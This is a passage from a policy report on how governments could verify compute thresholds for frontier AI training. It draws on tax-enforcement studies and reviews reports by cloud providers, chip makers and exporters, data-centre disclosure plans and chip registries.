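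*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found an even stronger offset in Ecuador. The tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with information from third parties, then wrote to firms whose declared revenue was too low and asked them to correct their returns. Firms that responded declared more revenue, and if the letter stated the third-party figure, they tended to match it. But for each extra dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of extra costs.

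If such a firm adds $100,000 of revenue and $96,000 of costs, its taxable profit rises by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the authority collects $1,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have collected if the costs had stayed the same. Some of the added costs may have been real, since a firm that hides sales may also leave out the purchases that went with them. But this is unlikely to explain the whole increase in costs.

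These results are consistent with the Danish ones. A salary report covers almost all of an employee's taxable income, but a sales report leaves out the costs that a business subtracts, and the tax office often has no independent record of those costs.

Telling people exactly what the authority knows, as the Ecuadorian letters did, also has a drawback. A developer that used two providers and finds only one on its statement of reported chip-hours knows that it can safely leave out the other. The authority could instead tell the developer that it holds reports from providers without giving the amounts, much as the Finnish tax office mentioned its ownership data to landlords. The developer would then not know what is missing, but honest developers would lose the chance to correct a provider's mistake early.

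### The unreported cost line in compute

A compute report resembles a report on sales more than one on wages. The compute threshold applies to the training of one model, but developers also use chips for other work. The calculation is roughly:

compute used to train the model = total compute used − compute used for everything else.

A cloud provider can report the chip-hours from which the authority estimates a developer's total compute. The developer then subtracts the compute it used for other work, including running finished models for customers, small experiments and training separate models, much as a firm subtracts its costs. The authority may have no independent record of the amount subtracted.

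For example, suppose a developer used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, nearly all of it to train one model, which puts the model above California's threshold of 10^26. If the provider's records imply the same total, the developer could accept that figure but claim that 40% of the compute went to serving customers. That would leave 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for training, so the model would appear to be below the threshold. The report would have forced the developer to be honest about its total compute, but not to declare the model.

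Firms in Ecuador paid a little more tax even after adding costs, but a compute threshold is all or nothing. A developer that gets its figure just below the line avoids every duty that depends on it. How large a false claim it needs depends on how far above the line it is:

| Total compute implied by provider reports | Share the developer must attribute to other work to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
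| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 17% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 33% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 80% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 90% |

Reports of total compute are likely to reveal more about developers that do little except train models than about those with large commercial services. A company with a popular chatbot might truthfully claim that it used 90% of its compute to serve customers, but the same claim would be implausible from a start-up with no product.

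Developers could also report one training effort as several. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and improves it with another 4 × 10^25, California counts both, which puts the total above the threshold. But the developer might describe the later work as training a different model, and the provider's bill would be the same either way.

Tax authorities can reduce this kind of offset by obtaining separate records of costs, as some do through value-added tax, where one firm's purchase is another firm's sale. For compute, the authority would need evidence of what the developer did with the chips as well as how many hours it rented them. It could start by requiring large users to declare how they divided their compute between training each model, serving customers and other work. A developer hiding a model would then have to put a false breakdown in writing, just as firms in Ecuador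 had to enter their extra costs on a return, where an auditor could question them.

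## Paired records in supply chains and what compute markets lack

Under a value-added tax (VAT), a sale between two firms appears in the books of both, so the tax office has a second record of a firm's costs. The tax also gives the buyer a reason to want the sale recorded. Studies in Chile and Brazil show how much this helps and where it stops working. Compute rentals also leave two records, but neither party has a reason to show them to a compute authority.

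### How a sale leaves two records

Under VAT, a firm owes tax on its sales and subtracts the tax on its purchases. Suppose that, at Chile's rate of 19%, a mill sells flour to a baker for 100,000 pesos and the baker sells bread to the public for 150,000. If the mill has no purchases to subtract, it owes 19,000 pesos. The baker owes 28,500 on the bread, minus a credit of 19,000 for the flour, which leaves 9,500. The government collects 28,500 in total.

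The baker needs the mill's invoice to claim the credit. If the mill leaves the sale out of its books, it saves 19,000 pesos, but the baker's copy of the invoice contradicts those books. The mill could ask the baker to hide the sale too, but then the baker would lose its 19,000-peso credit. The mill would gain what the baker lost, so no discount could leave both better off.

This conflict disappears when the baker sells to the public. Someone buying a loaf has no credit to claim, and so no use for an invoice. If the baker hides 50,000 pesos of bread sales, it saves 9,500 pesos and no customer loses anything. The problem can also spread up the chain. A baker that hides all its sales pays no VAT on them, so it doesn't need the credit and may be willing to buy flour without an invoice, which lets the mill hide its sale too.

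Even in sales between firms, the two records deter evasion only if the seller thinks someone may compare them. When researchers studied the system in Chile, most firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit.

### What happened when Chile warned firms

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz 2015) tested the system in two experiments with the Chilean tax authority. In the larger one, the authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, mailing most of them in December 2008. It told the firms it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 other firms received no letter.

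The warning raised the median firm's monthly VAT by 7.6% over the next four months, and the effect disappeared after about 15 months. Another group of firms, which received a letter about new features on the tax authority's website, did not change what they declared, so hearing from the tax office alone doesn't explain the response to the warning.

Pomeranz tested whether paired records mattered by looking at 133,156 firms that sold both to other firms and to consumers. The table shows how the warning changed the probability that a firm declared more than in the same month a year earlier.

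| What the firm declared | Effect of the warning | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | +1.33 percentage points | 0.21 |
| Sales to other firms | +0.12 points | 0.19 |
| Purchases | +0.16 points | 0.21 |

An auditor can find a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a record of it. So if firms had been hiding sales to other firms as much as their other sales, the threat of an audit should have affected declared sales to other firms more. It affected them much less, and the true effect could be zero. The most likely explanation is that firms were already declaring most of their sales to other firms because those customers had the invoices.

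The authority assigned the letters at random, but it couldn't randomly assign who bought from whom. Sales to consumers may differ in other ways, or firms may have thought the warning was mainly about shop sales. Pomeranz saw no sign of this misunderstanding when testing the letters on almost 100 firm representatives beforehand. The percentages also measure how often firms declared more than the year before, not how much money they had been hiding.

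The Chilean result suggests that, for compute, announced inspections will add most where no outside record exists, as in a developer's own data centre. If a provider already files reports on a customer and the authority reads them, warning that customer of an inspection may change little.

### How an audit warning reached suppliers

The other experiment involved 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the authority suspected of evasion. Many had declared lower sales than purchases month after month without going out of business. The authority told a random half of them that it would audit them in mid-2009, and later summoned all 5,600. It audited only about 27% of them because of administrative delays and a large earthquake. Auditors used the audited firms' books to identify 2,829 suppliers and clients from the months before the warning.

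The warning made suppliers of the warned firms 4.28 percentage points more likely than suppliers of the other firms to declare more VAT than a year earlier, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Clients of the warned firms showed no effect, which suggests that the invoices were responsible. A firm that expects an audit wants proof of its purchases, and once a supplier has issued an invoice, hiding the sale becomes risky. If suppliers had only heard rumours of tougher enforcement, clients would probably have heard them too.

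These small firms had been subject to VAT all along, so the chance to claim credits had not been enough to keep them honest. They were probably right to think that nobody would check their books. Pomeranz concludes that paper trails work only when combined with a credible threat of audits.

### Paying consumers to ask for receipts

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to fix the weak last step by giving consumers a reason to ask for receipts. From October 2007, shoppers could give their taxpayer number at the till, and shops had to send their receipts to the tax authority every month. The state took 30% of the VAT each shop paid and divided it among the customers who had given their numbers, in proportion to their spending. The rebate averaged about 1% of a purchase. Customers who signed up online also received a lottery ticket for every $50 they spent, and could check which receipts a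 shop had reported and complain about missing ones.

*Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) estimates that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years. The estimate compares 92 retail sectors with 120 wholesale sectors, which sell mainly to other firms, so the programme affected them less. The state didn't assign sectors to the programme at random, but reported sales in the two groups had moved closely together for almost four years before it started.

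Retailers also declared higher costs, as the firms in Ecuador had done, but not enough to cancel out the extra sales. False costs are harder to claim under VAT because one firm's cost has to be another firm's sale. After paying for the rewards, the state still collected 9.3% more tax.

It is not obvious why shops didn't simply outbid the state. On a $100 purchase, a shop paid about $4 in VAT on average, and the customer's share was about $1.20. The shop could have offered $1.50 off for skipping the receipt and still kept $2.50. Naritomi argues that such deals are costly because the shop has to make them again and again, and every customer who hears the offer learns that the shop is evading tax. Suppose that each of N customers has a small, independent chance ε of informing the authority, and that an auditor without a tip would find the evasion with probability d. The chance that an audit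 exposes the shop is then

1 − (1 − d)(1 − ε)^N.

If an auditor would find nothing without a tip and each customer has a 0.1% chance of informing, the chance of detection is 1% with ten customers and 63% with a thousand. The evidence fits this explanation. The programme had larger effects in sectors with many different customers or many small purchases, and firms reported 3% more revenue after the first complaint against them.

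A developer and a cloud provider could make a secret deal much more easily, because a single contract may cover a whole training run. Their staff could still expose it. If fifty employees knew about the deal and each had the same 0.1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform would be about 5%. But many of the provider's engineers might see that a customer was renting a huge cluster without knowing that the customer had failed to declare its model.

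### How compute markets differ

Compute is easier to monitor in one respect, because a few companies own most of it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also notes Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A compute authority could therefore learn a great deal from a handful of firms, whereas the Chilean tax office had to monitor hundreds of thousands.

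Compute is harder to check after the event than physical goods. A tax inspector who doubts a baker's figures can count the sacks in the storeroom and work out how much flour the baker must have used. A chip-hour can't be stored, and using it leaves behind only logs and perhaps a model. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't tell from them who used them last March.

Counting a provider's chips is still useful, because it limits how much computing the provider can have rented out. A provider with 100,000 chips has at most 876 million chip-hours to offer in a year. If it reports renting out 600 million, the other 276 million were idle, used for its own work, or rented to a customer it left out of the report.

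By a rough calculation, the 276 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for almost four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. At 40% of that speed, each run would take about 70 million chip-hours.

Resale complicates matching for both chips and cloud services. Each time a firm resells flour under VAT, the sale produces another invoice, which the next buyer wants in order to claim a tax credit. A chip buyer has no credit that depends on a report to the compute authority. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market in which some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell, and others go through resellers. A few large distributors supply these resellers, many of which are small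 firms around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip through this network.

Cloud companies also rent from one another. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Google rents capacity to Anthropic too. If a company rented chips from a provider and then rented them to a developer, the company and the provider might both report the same chip-hours. The authority would then count them twice unless the reports identified the cluster. If only the provider reported, it would name the company that rented from it but not the developer.

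The most important difference is that neither a cloud provider nor its customer gains by sending their agreed invoice to a compute authority. The invoice is probably accurate, because the provider wants payment for every chip-hour and the customer will challenge any it didn't use. But a developer that wants to stay undeclared would lose from the report, and the provider would have extra work and perhaps an unhappy customer.

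Ordinary tax law preserves some of the conflict. A developer deducts its cloud spending from its taxable profit, and in a country with VAT it may also claim a credit, so it will want an invoice even if it hopes to avoid a compute report. The authority could compare the provider's report with the developer's accounts, but those accounts record spending rather than chip-hours. $200 million could buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 each or 50 million at $4, and only the larger quantity is enough for the training run above. Tax offices also generally keep such records confidential, so a legislature might have to give the compute authority access to them.

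A government could copy São Paulo and reward developers for getting their provider to file a report, but this would probably attract developers that planned to declare anyway. Evasion was worth $50 million to the developer in the earlier example, so a reward large enough to compete with it would be extremely expensive. A developer also has to persuade only one provider not to report, rather than bribe thousands of customers as a shop would have to do to cancel out the state's reward.

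The check on the last step in the chain is even weaker for compute than for VAT. When a shop sells to a customer, the state can pay the customer to ask for a receipt. The compute threshold applies when a developer uses chip-hours to train a model. This happens inside the developer's own firm without a sale, so the state has no customer to reward.

### What could be matched in four arrangements

How much the authority can match depends on how the developer gets its compute.

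| Arrangement | Record that exists | Who holds it | What the authority could match it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental at arm's length | Contract, invoices and usage logs | Provider; the developer has the contract and invoices | Developer's declaration and accounts; number of chips the provider bought |
| Rental from a provider that has invested in the developer | The same, plus agreements on shares or cloud credits | Provider and developer, which now share an interest | Both companies' audited accounts; number of chips the provider bought |
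| Owner-operated compute | Purchase records for the chips; internal logs; electricity bills | Chip seller, developer and electricity supplier | Chip seller's records with the developer's inventory; electricity use with declared computing work |
| Chips bought through resellers | A series of invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | A different firm at each step | Each seller's record with the next buyer's; serial numbers with the chips in the data centre |

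Rental at arm's length comes closest to an ordinary sale between firms, because the provider has no stake in the developer's model and the two companies keep separate books. Investment weakens this independence. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent compute to the company they backed. If a provider owns 20% of a developer that gains $50 million by evading the rules, its share of the gain is $10 million. Such stakes give the authority less reason to treat the companies' records as independent, though they don't mean that any of these companies would falsify a report.

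Payment in shares or cloud credits can also make the accounts harder to use. A developer that pays partly in shares may have a much smaller cash bill than another customer with the same chip-hours. The number of chips the provider bought is a better check, because a chip maker's sales records do not depend on how the provider charges its customers.

When a company runs its own chips, the electricity supplier's bill may be the only record of use that an outside company holds. A training run across tens of thousands of chips uses a lot of power, so the supplier's meter can show that the data centre was busy, but not whether the chips were training one large model or answering customers' questions. The chip seller's record shows how many chips the company bought, but not how long they ran.

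There may not even be an outside chip seller to report a sale. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designs itself. The companies that manufacture these chips for Google hold the nearest outside records. A reporting rule that covered only sales of finished chips or servers would probably miss these chips.

Chip purchases through resellers produce many documents, including purchase orders, commercial invoices and warehouse delivery records. Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge these documents or hide behind obscure ownership structures, and they expect document checks alone to work mainly against less sophisticated evaders. The authority also has little power over a small foreign reseller that doesn't answer its letters.

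With chips, a government might recreate the conflict that makes VAT work by requiring anyone who operates a large data centre to show an invoice, with serial numbers, for every chip in it. A buyer would then want a proper invoice, as the baker does, and a reseller that preferred to hide the sale would lose customers. In Chile, warning a buyer of an audit made its suppliers declare more, so inspecting data-centre operators might similarly improve the records of the firms that sold them the chips. The rule would work only in countries that adopted it, so a reseller could still supply buyers elsewhere without an invoice.

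### How much frontier compute is rented

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The figures cover research, training and running finished models. They are given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The right-hand column shows each developer's main source of compute.

| Developer | Compute use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
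|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They mostly rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The two developers account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents in the table. On this basis, about 48% of the five developers' compute was rented and about 52% was owner-operated, counting a parent company's chips as the developer's own.

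The split is approximate because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates them from power capacity and spending. The rented share could be as low as about 30% or as high as about 64%, but only if the errors in every estimate shifted the split the same way, which is unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has also signed deals to rent cloud compute, so some of what counts here as owner-operated was probably rented.

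Reports on rentals would therefore cover roughly half of this compute, including nearly everything that OpenAI and Anthropic use but very little of what the other three use. Much of the rented half comes from providers that have invested in the customer, so reports from providers with no such stake would cover less than 48%.

The ownership pattern is already changing. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic had owned all the compute it was using in December 2025, the rented share would have been 28% instead of 48%. SpaceX's new rental business has the opposite effect, because a provider can now report on the use of chips that SpaceX could have used itself.

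For the largest developers, the total alone reveals little about any particular model. Under the same assumptions as before, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in less than two days. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between running models for users and research and development. A report that OpenAI used far more than 10^26 FLOP in a month would therefore be unsurprising.

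All five companies are well known, so the authority would hardly need a cloud report to find them. It would learn more from reports on developers it had never heard of. There is a lot of compute for such developers to use, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%, so if OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the world had roughly 12 to 17 million.

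To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, an undeclared developer would need about 32,000 H100s, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the world's supply. If only the five largest owners had to file reports, the remaining 29% of the world's compute would amount to at least 3.4 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for more than a hundred such runs at the same time. Some of those chips sit in clusters too small for such a run, and others belong to large companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave that a reporting rule could easily include. But a rule that covered 71% of compute could still leave an evader with plenty of places to train.

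## Reports by chip makers and sellers

When a developer trains on its own chips, no cloud provider has billing records of the training, so most of the outside evidence has to come from the companies that made and sold the chips. Each sale between the factory and the data centre leaves a record, and US export rules already require some sellers to send theirs to the government. Those rules are meant to keep advanced chips away from China, so the reports cover some sales that matter little for compute thresholds and miss others that matter a great deal.

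### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia and most other AI chip companies design chips but have no factories, so they order their chips from a foundry, which manufactures other firms' designs. The designer then sells the finished chips to a server builder, which typically puts eight in each server. The servers may pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach their final owner.

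| Transfer | Record | What the record doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry to designer | Order and invoice, with product and quantity | Who will buy the chips |
| Designer to server builder | Invoice, with chip model and quantity | Who will buy the servers |
| Server builder to distributor | Invoice and delivery papers, with server model | Who will use the servers |
| Distributor to reseller | Invoice and delivery papers | Whether the reseller will sell them abroad |
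| Reseller to chip owner | Invoice, plus customs papers if the servers cross a border | Whether the chips will stay where they were delivered |
| Delivery to the data centre | Delivery receipt and inventory entry | What the chips compute |

The units change along the supply chain. One Nvidia B200 contains two large pieces of silicon, some pieces turn out to be faulty, and a server invoice may count servers instead of chips. An authority would have to convert a foundry's figures and a server builder's figures to the same unit before comparing them.

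Chips are hardest to track between the distributors and the final owner. An authority could easily collect reports from the few large distributors, but each report would name only the next buyer. Suppose a distributor sells 500 chips to each of 40 resellers. Its report would be accurate, but would show no buyer with nearly enough chips for a frontier training run. If one developer then bought all 20,000 chips, and they were H100s, it could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. The authority could learn of this only from the resellers' invoices, and a developer trying to hide its purchases would choose resellers that don't file reports.

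### Quarterly reports from foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls for the US Commerce Department. In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule meant to help foundries comply with the controls on advanced chips. One provision, 15 CFR 743.9, requires foundries to report every quarter on the data-centre chips they make for certain designers. According to the text in BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), a report must contain:

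- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the product names, and the model numbers if the foundry knows them
- the number of chips the foundry sold to the designer that quarter
- a completed know-your-customer (KYC) form, which helps establish who the designer is

The foundry has 30 days after the end of the quarter to file. The reporting quarters start in February, May, August and November, so BIS might not learn of a sale on 1 May until 30 August.

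The reporting duty applies to chips for "authorized" designers. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), an authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a close US ally, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to give the foundry the necessary information. Foundries don't have to report sales to authorized designers that are also on BIS's list of "approved" designers, companies that BIS considers unlikely to let their chips reach forbidden buyers.

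That exemption makes sense for export controls, because BIS wants to know about unfamiliar customers. It works poorly for compute thresholds, because the largest AI chip designers are the most likely to be on the approved list. The reports therefore probably miss most of the world's AI chips. If Google is an approved designer, for example, the foundry doesn't report the chips it makes for Google, and there is no chip seller to report them instead.

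A compute authority could close this gap by requiring foundries to file the same report on chips they make for approved designers. Few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and they already count what they ship. The authority would then have an outside count of the chips made for Google and a production total to compare with Nvidia's reported sales.

Since November 2026, foundries have also needed a licence to ship data-centre chips for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS therefore learns about less established designers from a quarterly report or a licence application, but the biggest designers need not appear in either.

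### Monthly reports from exporters

The newer duty is part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026. The rule limits Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted to forbidden buyers from these countries than from most others.

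Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter reports the transactions monthly under a new provision, 15 CFR 743.10. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the exporter must file by the first business day of the month after the transaction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the duty also applies to firms that ship chips onward from another country or transfer them within one of the five.

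The table below lists the required fields, as given in a National Law Review article (2026), and how a compute authority could use them.

| Field | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Add up purchases by different subsidiaries of one company |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Find out where the chips went and whether someone other than the buyer will use them |
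| Export classification, product name and stock code | Identify the type of chip |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Calculate the chip's peak speed |
| Quantity | Calculate the peak speed of the whole purchase |
| Transaction date | Estimate when training could have started |

US export rules measure a chip's capacity in TPP, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a matching figure of about 750 H100s for 12 million TPP, the threshold for the remote-access limit.

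These reports arrive much sooner than the foundries' do. If an exporter ships chips on the last day of a month, its report is due the next business day. Buyers need time to install chips and train a model, so an authority with this information could often question a developer before its declaration was due.

The exemption also gives both the exporter and the buyer a reason to want the report. The exporter must report to ship without a licence, and the buyer does not want to wait for one. A cloud provider and its customer have no such reason. A compute law could use the same approach by offering faster approval or less paperwork for sales that the seller reports.

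The monthly reports cover only a small part of the market. An ordinary sale to a data centre in Texas or Germany doesn't require one. Sales in the five countries to companies without a US headquarters or parent require a licence instead, so BIS may get similar information from the application. Chip smugglers will file neither reports nor licence applications. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

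The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User programme. BIS created the programme in 2024 so that it could vet an overseas data centre once and then let US exporters ship to it without a separate licence for each order (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The programme also provided for inventory reports to BIS twice a year, which could have been compared with exporters' reports to check whether data centres still had the chips they were sent.

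### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia, one of the five countries, may soon collect records from the data centres that import chips. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the country would legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know where each data centre is and which companies are behind it. At the time, 55 of the 117 data-centre projects it had approved were operating.

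The government is still considering the plan, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry drafting a bill on data centres expects to put it before Parliament in 2027.

Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. The original exporter's report would have been accurate on the day of the sale. Someone would have to check the data centre later to discover that the chips had left.

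If the plan becomes law, the US and Malaysian governments will both hold records of the same shipments. Suppose exporters tell BIS that they sent 10,000 chips to a company in Malaysia, but the company's data centres declare only 8,000 imports. If the two governments share their figures, either could ask about the other 2,000. Johari has said that Malaysia would give US officials information about facilities holding particular GPUs if they asked.

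But the disclosure duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, so a developer could train on other chips without declaring them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out in The Jakarta Post that companies that lease out data centre space may also know little about who uses the chips inside. Confidentiality agreements cover most operators' dealings with their customers, and in November the trade ministry still had no details of the operators' customers in China.

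Electricity use is a poor way to count chips. The *Tom's Hardware* article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and a B200 as 1,000 watts. If cooling, networking and other equipment double these figures, a data centre drawing 40 megawatts could be running about 29,000 H100s or 20,000 B200s, and the B200s would together be considerably faster.

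A power reading can still reveal a large shortfall. At their rated power, 30,000 H100s use 21 megawatts, excluding other equipment. If a data centre declares that many but never draws more than 5 megawatts, most of them must be idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. This may be innocent, because operators may install chips long after importing them. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would require physical inventories or a way to track individual processors.

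### Matching shipments with inventories

An authority would use sales reports to compare the chips a company received with those it can account for. The table gives an invented example for one data-centre operator over a year.

| | Number of chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped to the operator | 50,000 | Sellers' reports |
| Installed | 41,000 | Operator's inventory |
| In storage or in transit | 3,500 | Warehouse and shipping records |
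| Returned to the seller | 1,500 | Seller's refund records |
| Resold | 2,000 | New owner's report |
| Unexplained | 2,000 | None |

The operator can't account for 2,000 H100s, or 4% of its chips. This might be a clerical error, and those chips would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their peak speed. But an operator with a million chips and the same 4% discrepancy would be missing 40,000, enough to perform that many operations in about ten weeks. The authority should therefore set its tolerance as a number of chips instead of a percentage.

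Small discrepancies can also add up. If 16 operators each lost track of 2,000 chips and one developer obtained them all, that developer would have 32,000 chips, enough for a 90-day run. An authority that reviewed the operators one at a time might dismiss each discrepancy as minor.

The number of installed chips in the table is easier to fake than the returns or the resale. The seller can confirm the returns and the new owner can confirm the resale, but the installed count comes from the operator. If the operator had secretly sold the missing 2,000 chips, it could claim to have installed 43,000, and the totals would match. Someone would have to visit the data centre to detect the false count.

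Serial numbers would make that visit much easier. With a list of them from the sellers, inspectors could choose 100 at random and ask to see those chips, instead of counting all 43,000. If 2,000 chips were missing, the inspectors would have a better than 99% chance (1 − (41,000/43,000)^100) of finding that at least one of the 100 was missing, unless the operator could borrow or relabel chips. The new monthly report doesn't include serial numbers, although adding them would probably cost sellers little.

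### A register of chip owners

A chip registry covering the whole market would record each chip's serial number and current owner, and the buyer and seller would both have to confirm every sale. The registry could then produce an up-to-date list of everyone who owned enough chips for a large training run, including a developer that had split its purchases among 40 resellers.

Such a registry could also give resellers a reason to report. When people sell a car, they tell the licensing office so that they don't receive the new owner's fines. Similarly, if the law held the registered owner responsible for a chip, a reseller would want the buyer to confirm the sale. The seller and buyer could still agree to hide the sale, but the seller would then have to explain the missing chip whenever an inspector asked to see it.

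An owner who cannot account for a chip could claim that it broke and was thrown away. The registry would therefore need proof of disposal, such as a receipt from the manufacturer or an approved recycler. Otherwise, owners could report working chips as scrap, and those chips could end up in an undeclared cluster.

Sales abroad are harder to track. If the buyer's country hasn't joined the registry, the last entry may show only that the chip was exported. The authority would know how many of these chips had been exported but not who was using them.

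A new registry would also start out missing the millions of AI chips that companies already own. Inventories from the five largest owners would cover a large share of them. The rest would take longer to register, since many smaller owners bought through resellers and may not have kept complete records.

### What chip ownership shows about training

A sales report can show that a company had too few chips to cross a compute threshold. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s. Each can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. Running nonstop at full speed, the 1,000 chips could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. The company could not have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in that time unless it also rented chips or bought some that nobody reported.

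The report can't show that a company crossed the threshold, because a company with enough chips may have used them for other work. It is still valuable evidence about developers that own their chips. The electricity supplier's meter doesn't separate the power used by chips from the power used by cooling fans, so only the seller, or the foundry if the developer designs its own chips, can independently report what kind of AI chips the developer bought and how many.

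Sales reports can also help inspectors decide which developers to visit. Suppose there are 200 AI developers and inspectors can visit ten a year. If inspectors find 80% of the breaches at the firms they visit, as in the earlier example, random visits give a developer in breach a 4% chance of being caught. If sales reports show that only 20 developers own enough chips to cross the threshold, and inspectors choose at random from those 20, the chance rises to 40%. This is well above the 10% needed to deter the developer in the earlier example, but still far too low if the penalty is only California's $1 million maximum.

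This only works if the list is nearly complete. A developer that secretly bought its chips through resellers would not be among the 20 firms on it. If inspectors visited only those firms, the developer's chance of being detected would fall from 4% to zero. Reserving two of the ten visits for the other 180 firms would raise that chance to just under 1%, which is still too low to deter anyone with much to gain. Requiring resellers to report would probably help more, because it would put the developer on the list.

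## Reports by cloud providers

Cloud providers' records contain more information about a developer's training than chip sellers' records do. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud providers to report large AI training runs by foreign customers, but the proposal stalled. The rule that BIS introduced in November 2026 instead restricts which customers data centres abroad may serve, and requires chip sellers to ask about those customers.

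### Know-your-customer checks for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI compute should identify their customers and report suspicious ones, as banks must. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced chips. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying, and the US government had no routine way of learning who was training the most powerful models.

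Their scheme would apply above a set total of operations. They suggested starting at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. The provider would track each customer's total from its chip-hours and begin the checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would then:

- establish the customer's legal identity, its directors and its beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it)
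- compare these details with government registries
- ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will rent it on to others
- watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that planned only to run finished models
- keep records of the compute it provided and of any customers it refused

The provider would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. An American developer with well-known investors could cross the threshold without appearing in any report. The scheme is closer to a bank's report of suspicious activity than to an employer's report of wages. The government could turn it into a general usage report by widening the profile to include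 every customer above the threshold.

The banking rules also show that a reporting duty can exist for years with little effect. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed many more reports. Their customers also became more evasive, as expected from the model in which the developer chooses its route.

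### The January 2024 proposal

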